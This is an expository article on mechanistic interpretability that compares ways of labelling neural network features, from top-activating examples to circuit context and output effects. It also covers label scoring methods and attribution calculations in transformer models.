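# Labelling neural network components by their circuit context

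## Components, circuits and labels

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by how its internal parts work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: break the network into components, describe what each component does, and test the descriptions. Labelling belongs to the second step. A label is a short description of one component, often a phrase such as "third-person feminine pronouns". Researchers may have millions of components to describe, so they usually use a separate language model to write the labels.

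The usual way to label a component is to collect the passages of input text on which it is most active and describe what they have in common. Newer methods also use the component's circuit context: what makes it active, what it affects later in the network, and which other components are active along with it. Whether this extra information makes labels more accurate is still an open question.

### Inside a language model

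A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, a learned vector for the token. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so later layers can use it.

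In each layer, attention moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes information within each position. Attention is split into several heads. Each head computes an attention pattern (how much each position draws on each earlier one) and moves information according to that pattern. An MLP contains neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a function that returns roughly zero when the sum is low. The result is the neuron's activation, and the neuron writes a fixed vector back into the stream in proportion to it. The activation varies across tokens and prompts, and researchers say that a neuron fires when its activation is high.

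After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream at the final position into one score, called an output logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit relative to the others, the higher the probability the model assigns to that token.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The prompt's final token is "is", so whatever the model computes about Dallas has to reach that position and raise the logit for "Austin" there.

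### From neurons to features

Most neurons are hard to label because they are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron fires on several unrelated kinds of input. Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads have the same problem. Whole layers are too coarse a unit to label.

The leading explanation is superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a particular combination of activations across many neurons. This works fairly well because only a few concepts are relevant to any one token, so the combinations rarely interfere with each other. But each neuron takes part in many combinations, so the texts on which it fires seem unrelated.

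A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to recover the combinations. It is a small network with one hidden layer, and its training task is to reproduce its own input, a vector $x$ of activations taken from the model:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The hidden vector $f$ has many times more entries than $x$, but the design forces nearly all of them to be zero for any one token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) studied autoencoders in which fewer than 60 hidden units were active at a time, though some had 131,000 or more. Each hidden unit is a feature. Its encoder weights determine when it is active, and its decoder weights give the direction it represents in the model's activations. Paulo and colleagues found that labels for features scored well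 above labels for neurons, even after they made the neurons sparse by keeping only the most active ones on each token.

A transcoder has much the same construction and a different target. It reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output. An autoencoder therefore describes what the model represents at one point, whereas a transcoder can stand in for a step of the computation. That makes it the better tool for following an effect from one feature to the next. The version that matters most here is the cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define by two equations:

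$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, and $a^{\ell}$ holds the activations of the features that read from it. JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. The second equation estimates the MLP output at layer $\ell$ as a sum of contributions from features at that layer and all earlier ones, so a single feature can write to many layers. If each layer had its own separate transcoder, carrying one piece of information forward would often require a chain of near-identical features.

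Replacing every MLP with the transcoder produces a replacement model, which is an imperfect copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer model, leaving out easy prompts where the original was more than 80% confident. Their best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the remaining prompts. To study a particular prompt, they therefore add an error term wherever the copy falls short and fix the attention patterns at their original values. The outputs then match exactly, but the mechanism may still differ, so any finding about the replacement model remains a hypothesis about the original until someone tests it there.

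### Circuits and the Dallas prompt

*Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2025) defines a circuit as the minimal computational subgraph responsible for a model's behaviour. To look for one, researchers draw an attribution graph, which records how the replacement model handled a single prompt. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the features active on them, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. Each edge from one node to another has an attribution, which is an estimate of how much the first node contributed to the second on this prompt, and it can be negative.

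Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph, typically cutting the number of nodes by a factor of ten while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained, but hundreds of nodes remain. They then merge nodes by hand into supernodes, groups of components that play the same role on a given prompt. In one example, the model has to give the acronym of an invented organisation with "Digital" in its name. Three features fire on that word, each sensitive to different spellings and contexts. They are grouped into one supernode because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, and all three promote the same later nodes. On another prompt, the same features might belong in separate supernodes.

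The model might answer the Dallas prompt by first retrieving "Texas" and then the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin. The graph by Lindsey and colleagues contains both routes, running in parallel. In the two-step route, features for "Dallas" promote features for "Texas", features for "capital" promote a supernode the researchers named "say a capital", and both paths lead to "say Austin". The other route is a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

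The researchers tested this account by steering, which means changing the activations of chosen components while the original model runs. When they set the "Dallas" features to a negative multiple of their normal value, the "Texas" features weakened, "say a capital" barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital" instead, the model produced continuations that were not capitals. They also took the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland and activated them in the Dallas prompt while suppressing "Texas", and the model answered "Sacramento".

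This is good evidence for the "Texas" step, partly because Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groupings before they measured the effects. In a joint report from several laboratories, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues also describe the same two steps, and the same kind of shortcut, in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. However, the example is one of the successes that Lindsey and colleagues chose to present. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their feature labels very rough.

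### Making and scoring a label

Ameisen and colleagues labelled their features mostly by hand because they found human labels more reliable than automatic ones. Few people have the time to do this. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites an estimate that an experienced analyst needs about two hours to work through the graph of one prompt.

The standard automatic pipeline comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), in which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI set out to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. They ran a large body of text through the model and recorded each neuron's activation on each token. They then showed GPT-4 a neuron's top-activating examples, the excerpts on which the neuron fired most strongly, along with the activation values. GPT-4 served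 as the explainer, the model that proposes a short label.

Then comes the score. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, receives the label and some text but no activations, and predicts how strongly the neuron fires on each token. If $s$ stands for the predicted activations and $a$ for the true ones, the simulation score is their correlation:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{cov}(s, a)}{\sigma_s\,\sigma_a}$$

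A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron, and a score near 0 means the label was no help. Bills and colleagues also devised a causal score, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*. The test replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones during a run and measures how far the model's output shifts, compared with replacing them with a constant average. It takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly relied on the correlation.

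Most neurons' labels scored poorly. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a label that scored at least 0.8. Polysemantic neurons are probably part of the reason. In layer 10, neurons averaged 0.147. Bills and colleagues also searched the layer's activations for directions that were easy to explain, and these averaged 0.718. The comparison favours the directions because the search optimised for the score, but it still suggested that improving the labels would require better components.

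Paulo and colleagues applied the pipeline to sparse features and made it cheap: they estimated that labelling a million features would cost $200. They collected activations over 10 million tokens of web text and gave the explainer (Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta) 40 excerpts of 32 tokens for each feature. They drew the excerpts from the feature's whole range of activation because labels based only on the top examples tended to be too narrow.

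They also changed the scoring. A sparse feature is inactive on almost all text, so a label is most useful when it distinguishes the rare passages that activate the feature from the rest. In detection scoring, a language model reads the label and a mixture of passages, and marks the ones on which it expects the feature to be active. The score depends on how often it is right. A 2024 blog post from EleutherAI, the open-source research group where most of the team worked, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad because it fits many other passages as well, yet it can still get a high correlation in simulation scoring. The label "stop after don't" is too narrow because it misses "stop" after "won't". Detection scoring can penalise both mistakes, but only if the test passages include cases that reveal them, and a random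 sample of non-activating text may not contain "stop" at all.

Detection does not test whether the scoring model can identify which token activated the feature, because the model judges each passage as a whole. Paulo and colleagues therefore pair it with a variant they call fuzzing, in which some tokens in the passage are highlighted and the scoring model has to decide whether the highlighting is correct. With Llama as the scoring model, detection costs about $590 per 100,000 features, compared with about $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation. When people rated labels against text, detection scores matched their ratings almost as closely as simulation scores did, with rank correlations of 0.59 and 0.60, and fuzzing scores matched them more closely, at 0.69.

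In later work, *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces this pipeline's free-text labels with a structured pattern language. Instead of proposing a single label, *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses an agent to test competing labels on prompts written for the purpose.

### One component, two descriptions

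Simulation and detection both test when a component is active but not what its activity does downstream, which matters a good deal for the Dallas prompt. A transformer predicts the next token from the residual stream at the last position, which here holds the word "is", so a component that promotes "Austin" at the end of the prompt will often be active on "is". Someone who looked only at where this component fired could correctly label it "fires on the word is", and someone who looked at the logits could correctly label it "promotes Austin".

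*Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* gives a real example of this. Feature 74108 in layer 20 of a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma-2-2B peaks on "is" in prompts on various subjects, most strongly just before "capital". The post labels it "Say (Capital)", and by the same rule a feature that peaks on "is" before "Austin" becomes "Say (Austin)". The rule deserves some caution because it takes the name from the nearest content word in the text, and the steering experiments that would show whether the feature raises that word's logit were still planned.

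The two descriptions also lead to different predictions. If "fires on the word is" were a complete description, the component would be active in "the sky is blue", which detection could test. If the component promotes "Austin", suppressing it in the Dallas prompt should make "Austin" less likely, which only an intervention can test.

Ameisen and colleagues call components of the first sort input features and find them mostly in early layers. They call components that promote particular tokens output features, which are common in late layers, and name them in the form "say X". Both sorts are fairly easy to label. The abstract features of the middle layers are harder to label, so Ameisen and colleagues may look at the texts on which a feature is active, the tokens it directly promotes or suppresses, and the other features it connects to.

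## What labels from top-activating examples leave out

Top-activating examples give little direct evidence about a component's weaker activations, what makes it fire, or how its firing affects later parts of the network. A label can therefore fit the examples well and still describe the component poorly.

### Weaker activations

The best-known warning comes from a study of BERT, a 2018 Google language model that turns sentences into vectors for other software to use. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the final-layer vector that usually represents the whole sentence. They treated each of its 768 entries as a neuron and read the ten sentences that most activated a given neuron.

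"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" describes a neuron, number 221, whose top-activating sentences had a different theme in each of three datasets. In questions from Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs. In sentences from Wikipedia, they began with a date and described an event. In novels, they were about characters pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each dataset suggested a clear label that did not fit the other two, which the paper calls an interpretability illusion.

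To find out how common the illusion was, the researchers used four datasets with about 625,000 sentences in total. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from 25 randomly chosen neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. The researchers also tried 33 random directions in the same space, which they had no reason to think were meaningful, and both annotators found a pattern in 82% of those sets. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a component represents that pattern.

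Bolukbasi and colleagues trace much of this to the geometry of BERT's vectors. Similar sentences lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction in one dataset are often close together and therefore similar, but in another dataset, different sentences lie furthest along that direction. Some of the patterns may also have been imaginary, since some annotators found patterns far more often than others.

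The study varied the dataset, not the strength of activation, but its results also matter for weaker activations. For a given neuron and pair of datasets, the activation ranges of the two top-ten lists overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, every top-ten sentence from one dataset activated the neuron less than every top-ten sentence from the other. Pooling two such datasets would remove the weaker pattern from the top ten, even though the neuron would still respond to those sentences as before.

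Looking at the whole range of activation gave more stable results. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often particular tokens appeared in each group. In the Quora questions, for example, "quick" became steadily rarer as the activation of neuron 275 rose. Within a single dataset, between 23% and 30% of neuron and token pairs had a steady trend of this kind, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% had one in all four datasets, still far more than expected by chance. Some directions in BERT seem to have a general meaning, but the researchers argue that it is hard to identify from the top sentences alone.

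These results are for neurons in one layer of an old model. Sparse features should be more consistent because they should be less polysemantic. In 2026, one researcher ran an informal test on 40 random features from layer 41 of Google's Gemma 3 27B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a label for each feature from its five strongest examples. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then tried to use each label to tell examples 6 to 15 from passages that activate other features. The detection and fuzzing scores were close to chance.

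One feature got a label about Redbubble, a website that sells printed goods. Its top three examples mentioned Redbubble, but the fourth, which the explainer had also seen, seemed to come from the help page of a shop selling honey. The seventh was a software release note, and the eighth was an encyclopedia-style article about an Indian bandit.

This evidence is weak. The sample is small, and the researcher suspected that either the labelling or the scoring was broken, and later judged the split between the top five and the next ten inadequate. Labels based on a language model's descriptions of the activations, rather than on the excerpts, also scored near chance, so the fault may lie in the scoring or in these particular features. The test also didn't include labels based on the full range of activation, so it can't show that a broader sample would have done better.

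Broadening the sample is easy. An explainer can read examples from the whole range of activation, as in the pipeline by Paulo and colleagues, and from several datasets, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend. But more excerpts of the same kind do not show why the component fired.

### What made the component fire

The activation values in an excerpt mark the token on which a component fired. The cause may be elsewhere, because attention can bring in information from any earlier token. In the Dallas prompt, the label "fires on the word is" may have the location right but miss the cause, which could be "Dallas" and "capital" several tokens before. (Researchers can measure the distance between a neuron and the tokens that drive it, which matters later for labels based on a chosen set of prompts.)

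An explainer can sometimes infer the cause from the surrounding text. If "capital" comes shortly before the active token in every excerpt, it is an obvious candidate for the cause. However, passages about capitals also tend to contain state names and the word "of", and the excerpts alone do not show which of these the component depends on. If the cause comes before the start of the excerpt, the explainer is not given it.

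Sharkey and colleagues treat the causes of a component's activity and its downstream effects as two separate things to explain. Their argument about probes also applies to labels from top-activating examples. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a concept from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations correlate with the concept, but the network may not use them. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that a probe can suggest a hypothesis, but confirming it takes further work, such as a causal intervention.

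Top-activating examples provide the same kind of correlational evidence as probes, but in the opposite direction. A probe starts from a concept and finds activations that correlate with it, whereas an explainer starts from the activations and finds a concept. The results for random directions in BERT show that such a correlation may mean little. A high label score is not enough to show that the correlation is meaningful, since labels can score well even on untrained networks.

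A direct test would replace "capital" with "governor", leave the rest of the sentence alone, and check whether the activation falls. Detection scoring only checks whether whole passages match the label. A component that depends on "capital" and one that depends on the names of states could get the same label and the same score if "capital" and state names usually appear together in the test passages.

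### What the component does to the output

A component's label can be a claim about what makes it active (a label of cause) or about what its activity does to the model's output (a label of effect). Top-activating examples yield a label of cause at best, and the effect can be quite different. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that fires mainly on text about business and competition, and promotes words to do with war. The cause and effect make sense together because the feature contributes to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

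The team's blog post, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describes another case, a feature in layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B that fires most strongly on words such as "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral". A natural label for what activates it would be "events". The tokens most associated with its output, however, are "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year". It seems to help the model write phrases such as "election year" and "inauguration day", so steering with it would probably be a poor way to get text about elections.

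Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared three sources of labels, with GPT-4o mini as the explainer for nearly all of them:

- **Top examples.** The explainer reads excerpts on which the feature is most active. The researchers took most of these labels from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their labels. The paper's name for the method is MaxAct.
- **Vocabulary projection.** This method, VocabProj, treats the feature's direction as if it were the final residual stream and converts it into one score per token: $$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$ Here $v_f$ is the feature's vector (for a sparse feature, its decoder direction), LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and $W_U$ is the matrix that normally produces the logits. The explainer reads the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. The model itself never has to run.
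- **Output change.** This method, TokenChange, starts by running the model on 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each and recording the logits. It then runs the same prompts again with the feature held at a high activation, and averages the change in each token's logit over all positions and prompts. The explainer reads the 20 tokens at each end of the list.

Vocabulary projection captures only the feature's direct effect on the logits, not its effects through later layers. Output change includes those indirect effects because it steers the model, but it sets the feature's activation artificially high.

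The team also combined the sources, either by giving the explainer all the raw data and asking for a single label, or by writing separate labels and joining them end to end. They also tried having a language model summarize the separate labels, but those summaries did worse.

#### The two tests

The input-based test checks labels that describe what activates a feature. Given the label, Gemini 1.5 Pro writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The researchers run all ten through the model that contains the feature and record the feature's highest activation in each. The label passes if the average is higher for the first five.

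The output-based test checks how well a label describes a feature's effect on the model's output. The researchers steer the feature while the model continues three short openings, such as "I think". They repeat this at four strengths, two positive and two negative, which produces twelve short texts. Each strength is chosen to shift the model's next-token probabilities by a set amount. They do the same for two other features picked at random. GPT-4o mini then reads the label and the three sets of texts, and chooses the set that matches the label. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

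The main results cover sparse features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and ordinary MLP neurons in the instruction-tuned version of the Llama model. Each cell gives the percentages of labels that passed the input-based and output-based tests, in that order. The 95% margins of error are 1 to 3 points.

| Source of the label | Gemma, residual stream | Gemma, MLP | Llama, residual stream | Llama Instruct, neurons |
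|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| Top examples, best of several labels | – | – | – | 89.8 / 39.0 |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| Output change | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| Top examples + projection, raw data | 66.9 / 52.0 | 56.6 / 38.6 | 36.9 / 68.9 | 86.7 / 40.7 |
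| Top examples + output change, raw data | 67.0 / 61.9 | 56.4 / 46.2 | 37.2 / 68.0 | 87.2 / 41.7 |
| Projection + output change, raw data | 53.1 / 63.0 | 24.3 / 46.6 | 20.9 / 67.4 | 72.4 / 44.3 |
| All three, raw data | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| All three, labels joined | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

The second row uses labels from Transluce, a research group whose pipeline writes several labels from the top examples and keeps the one with the best simulation score.

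For MLP features in Gemma, labels from top examples passed the output-based test 35.1% of the time. Given the margin of error, they predicted the features' effects on the output no better than guessing, although half of them passed the input-based test. For MLP features in GPT-2 small, the output-based figure was 34%. How much these labels miss varies a great deal, however. For residual-stream features in Llama, they passed the output-based test 71.8% of the time, about as often as labels from output change and more often than labels from vocabulary projection.

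Top examples do better on inputs for every model and feature type. Gur-Arieh and colleagues say that the other two methods do better on outputs just as consistently, but there are exceptions, including the Llama residual stream and the residual stream of GPT-2 small, where all three methods were within 1.3 points of each other.

Combining the sources usually helped. For both kinds of Gemma feature, a single label from all three sources did better on both tests than a label from any one of them. The gain was smaller or absent elsewhere, and for the Llama neurons, vocabulary projection alone had the best output score. Combining the raw data generally gave better input scores, while joining the labels gave the best output scores for most feature types. The researchers suspect that this is partly due to format. A longer, more detailed label makes it more likely that at least one generated sentence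 contains a word that activates the feature, while a shorter label is easier to match to a set of texts. Some of the improvement may therefore come from how well the labels suit the tests.

The input-based test is easier for neurons than for sparse features. A neuron has some activation on almost any text, so a useless label would probably pass about half the time. A sparse feature may be inactive on all ten sentences, which counts as a failure. It is therefore safer to compare scores within a column than between columns.

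The tests also resemble the methods they are meant to judge. Output change steers the feature and lists the tokens that become more likely. The output-based test also steers the feature, then has a judge look for matching words, so the method is unlikely to do badly. The judge has only two random alternatives to rule out, so a vague label can pass. A passing label may also have the direction of the effect wrong, because the researchers did not distinguish between concepts that a feature promotes and ones it suppresses.

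Human ratings support the overall ranking, though. Six graduate students rated labels for 100 sparse features in Gemma-2-2B. Labels from top examples were better at describing a feature's causes, and labels from vocabulary projection were better at describing its effects, but by less than expected. Labels that combined all three sources did best on both. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also cite an earlier study of neurons, in which Jing Huang and colleagues (2023) found that the GPT-2 neurons OpenAI had labelled lacked causal influence on the concepts in their labels.

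#### How the two kinds of label relate

To see what the extra information adds, the researchers compared labels from top examples and from vocabulary projection for 100 Gemma features. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, such as elections and years. For another 23%, the projection gave a broader version of the same concept, and for the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear relation. The researchers included only labels that had passed both tests, so agreement could well be lower among features in general.

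Output-based labels also made it possible to study features that have no top-activating examples. In some of the sparse autoencoders for Gemma, up to 29% of features are "dead", meaning they never activate on the dataset. The researchers took 1,850 of these and wrote prompts from their output-based labels and the tokens they affect most. The prompts activated 62% of the residual stream features in this sample and 9% of the MLP features. One of them, which promotes text about games and players, responded to a phrase about "player agency".

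This shows that a feature can be dead on one dataset and active on other text, but it is weaker evidence that the labels were right. The researchers tried up to 1,600 prompts per feature and counted any activation as a success. Prompts with just one ordinary token activated 73% of the revived features, while sentences written from the labels activated only 12%.

### Neuronpedia's labeller

Neuronpedia has since added information about the output to its labels. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, describes a labeller that gives the explainer three lists: the tokens on which the feature is most active, the tokens immediately after them, and the tokens whose logits the feature raises most. The explainer looks for a pattern in each list and has instructions to keep the label as short as possible.

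The site's previous method labelled features using their top-activating examples. For one feature in layer 21 of a transcoder for Gemma-2-2B, it produced a mixture of locations, political words and code. The tokens that the feature promotes are all cities, and the new label is "cities".

In a second, more awkward example, the old method labelled a layer 20 feature "citation numbers". The token after the most active one is "8" in all of the feature's top examples, so the new label is "say 8". But Lin notes that the tokens with the highest logits had nothing to do with the number 8. The feature might raise the probability of "8" indirectly, through later layers, or it might just tend to be active before an "8" without contributing to it. The list of following tokens can't distinguish between these explanations, because it comes from the dataset's text and not the model's output. So "say 8"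 describes an effect, but the evidence for it is still correlational. Steering the feature could test whether the effect is real.

Neuronpedia ran the labeller on layers 16 to 25 of the model and made the results the default labels in its attribution graphs. Lin supports the method with individual examples and acknowledges that the labeller may miss subtler patterns over longer passages, because it often reads lists of single tokens.

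### When top examples are enough

Top-activating examples are still a reasonable place to start. They require no circuit, replacement model or choice of prompt, and they work for any component whose activation can be recorded. One pass over a dataset yields examples for every component, so each label takes little compute.

Vocabulary projection takes even less compute. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that collecting activations for all the MLP features in Gemma-2-2B from a small dataset takes $3.9 \times 10^{16}$ arithmetic operations, while projecting the features onto the vocabulary takes $2.8 \times 10^{14}$, about 140 times fewer.

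Their estimate for output change is lower still, at $9.9 \times 10^{13}$ operations, but this looks like a mistake or a figure for only a few features. Each feature needs its own steered run of about 1,000 tokens, so by their rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), that estimate would cover about eight features. Output change would need more compute than the dataset pass after about 3,000 features, and the smallest Gemma autoencoder in the study has 16,000. Labelling a whole model therefore probably takes less compute with top examples than with output change.

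Top examples are also the best single source for labels that describe what activates a feature. In the MLP layers of GPT-2 small, 39.7% of labels from top examples passed the input-based test, compared with about 6% for each of the other methods. Top examples work especially well for features tied to one token, such as a feature that fires on "Dallas" wherever it appears, because the active token is also the cause and the excerpts make the pattern obvious. Many of these features are in early layers, where vocabulary projection is weakest. Output-based methods also work poorly for features that are hard to express as a list of tokens, such as one that depends on position in the text.

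How much these omissions matter depends on how the labels are used. Labels that describe what activates components may be enough to find those that respond to a given topic. Steering a model requires labels that describe the components' effects. Explaining how a model gets from "Dallas" to "Austin" requires both kinds of label, including for components in the middle of the path, which get much of their input from other components and affect the output mostly through other components.

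## Attribution: how much one component contributes to another

Each edge in an attribution graph has a number, and the calculation behind it is simplest for two transcoder features on the same token.

### The edge between two features

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, derived the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ in a later layer. The target's activation depends on a number called its preactivation:

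$$h_t = e_t \cdot x + b_t$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream at the target's layer, $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector and $b_t$ is a constant. The activation equals $h_t$ if $h_t$ is above the feature's threshold, and zero otherwise.

Because the residual stream is a sum, its dot product with $e_t$ is a sum too, and the output of each earlier attention head or MLP makes its own contribution to $h_t$. A transcoder divides an MLP's output further, into one term per active feature: the feature's activation $a_s$ times its decoder vector $d_s$. The source's contribution to the target is therefore

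$$E_{s \to t} = a_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

The activation $a_s$ changes with the prompt, but the dot product $d_s \cdot e_t$, called the virtual weight, depends only on learned weights and so is the same for every prompt.

Suppose two sources feed the same target. Source A has an activation of 6 and a virtual weight of 0.5, so it contributes 3. Source B has an activation of 0.5 and a virtual weight of 2, so it contributes 1. B has the larger weight, but A contributes three times as much on this prompt. If B's activation were 5 on another prompt, it would contribute 10.

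The derivation needs one approximation besides the transcoder itself. A transformer rescales the residual stream before passing it to each layer, by an amount that depends on the stream. Dunefsky and colleagues treat this scale as a constant estimated from the activations.

Features from sparse autoencoders have no such fixed weight if an MLP lies between them, because the strength of their connection through the MLP's neurons depends on the input. Dunefsky and colleagues describe a feature for Polish surnames that helps activate a later feature on one prompt. An experiment on that prompt can't show whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether Polish surnames always do. With virtual weights, a researcher can at least partly answer these questions by listing every feature with a strong connection to the later feature.

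### Interference between virtual weights

For a cross-layer transcoder feature, the virtual weight uses the sum of the vectors the feature writes before the target's layer. Millions of features share one residual stream, so nearly every pair has some connection, but many of these connections never matter. If two features are never active on the same input, a positive weight between them has no effect, however large it is. Ameisen and colleagues call such connections interference. When they listed the largest virtual weights of a "say a game name" feature, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

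To see how common the problem was, they examined the connections of 1,000 features over about 150 million tokens of text. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together. This is evidence of interference but not proof, because some of these pairs might be active together on other text. Negative weights are harder to judge, because a strong one may prevent the two features from being active together.

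One remedy, covered in the next section, is to use data on which features are active together. Another is to restrict the set of features. Ameisen and colleagues took the features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 two-number addition prompts, and most of the connections among them made sense. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" fed features that promote numbers ending in 5.

The addition prompts also exposed errors in labels. The researchers had concluded from one feature's text examples that it represented sums ending in 5, because of what came next in the text. It was actually a "6 + 9" feature, which comes one step earlier in the calculation.

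### Through attention, and on to the output

Any path from "Dallas" to "is" has to go through attention. An attention head $h$ multiplies the residual stream at the source's position by a fixed matrix $W_{OV}^h$, scales the result by an attention weight $\alpha_h$, and adds it to the stream at the target's position. The source's contribution through that head is

$$E_{s \to t}^{(h)} = a_s\,\alpha_h\,\big(e_t \cdot W_{OV}^h d_s\big)$$

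If A were on an earlier token, the attention weight $\alpha_h$ were 0.2, and the bracketed expression were 0.5, A would contribute $6 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.6$. The bracketed expression is again fixed, but $\alpha_h$ depends on the prompt.

A source can reach a target through one head, through several heads in succession, or straight along the residual stream. Ameisen and colleagues cover all of these paths with one formula:

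$$E_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell = \ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} (d_s^{\ell})^{\top} J_{\ell}\; e_t$$

The source is at layer $\ell_s$, the target is at layer $\ell_t$, and $d_s^{\ell}$ is the vector that the source writes at layer $\ell$. $J_{\ell}$ is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that relates changes in the residual stream at the source's position to changes at the target's. The researchers compute it by holding the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the normalisation scales at their values for this prompt. The remaining steps are linear, so $J_{\ell}$ is a sum over paths. A step along the residual stream leaves the vector unchanged, and a step through a head multiplies it by $\alpha_h W_{OV}^h$.

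One backward pass from a target gives the edges from all its sources, including tokens and error terms. These edges add up to the target's preactivation.

An edge to an output token uses the same formula, with $e_t$ replaced by the vector that turns the final residual stream into that token's logit. For a feature at the last position, the direct path through the residual stream contributes the feature's activation times its vocabulary projection score for that token, apart from differences in normalisation. So vocabulary projection is a list of virtual weights from one feature to the output tokens. A feature with a high score for a token would promote that token if it were active, but the score doesn't measure how active the feature is on a given prompt.

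### Attribution for ordinary neurons

A neuron's effect on a later neuron or a logit passes through nonlinear steps, so there may be no single weight to multiply by. The usual substitute is activation times gradient:

$$\text{Attr}(v) = v(x)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

Here $v(x)$ is the neuron's activation on the prompt $x$, and $m$ is the quantity to explain, such as a logit or another neuron's activation. The gradient is the rate at which $m$ changes when $v$ changes slightly. For a linear connection, the gradient is the weight, and the formula reduces to the one for features. For a nonlinear connection, the gradient can be close to zero at the neuron's current activation even if switching the neuron off would change $m$ a lot. Gradients also become noisy in deep networks.

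*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) leaves the model's forward pass unchanged but changes the rules of the backward pass. The new rules aim to keep the total attribution the same from layer to layer.

| Operation | Rule for the backward pass | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Treat the scale as a constant | Rescaling can make attributions collapse |
| Activation function (GELU or SiLU) | Treat it as multiplication by a constant | The curve breaks the link between input and output totals |
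| Attention | Treat the attention weights as constants | The input affects the output twice, directly and through the weights |
| Product of two values, as in a gated MLP | Halve the gradient | Each value would get credit for the whole product |
| Linear layer | Use the ordinary gradient, or a variant that reduces noise | – |

If a neuron multiplies 3 by 2, its output is 6. The gradient with respect to the first value is 2, so activation times gradient gives that value an attribution of $3 \times 2 = 6$. The second value also gets 6, for a total of 12. The halving rule reduces each attribution to 3, so the total equals the neuron's output.

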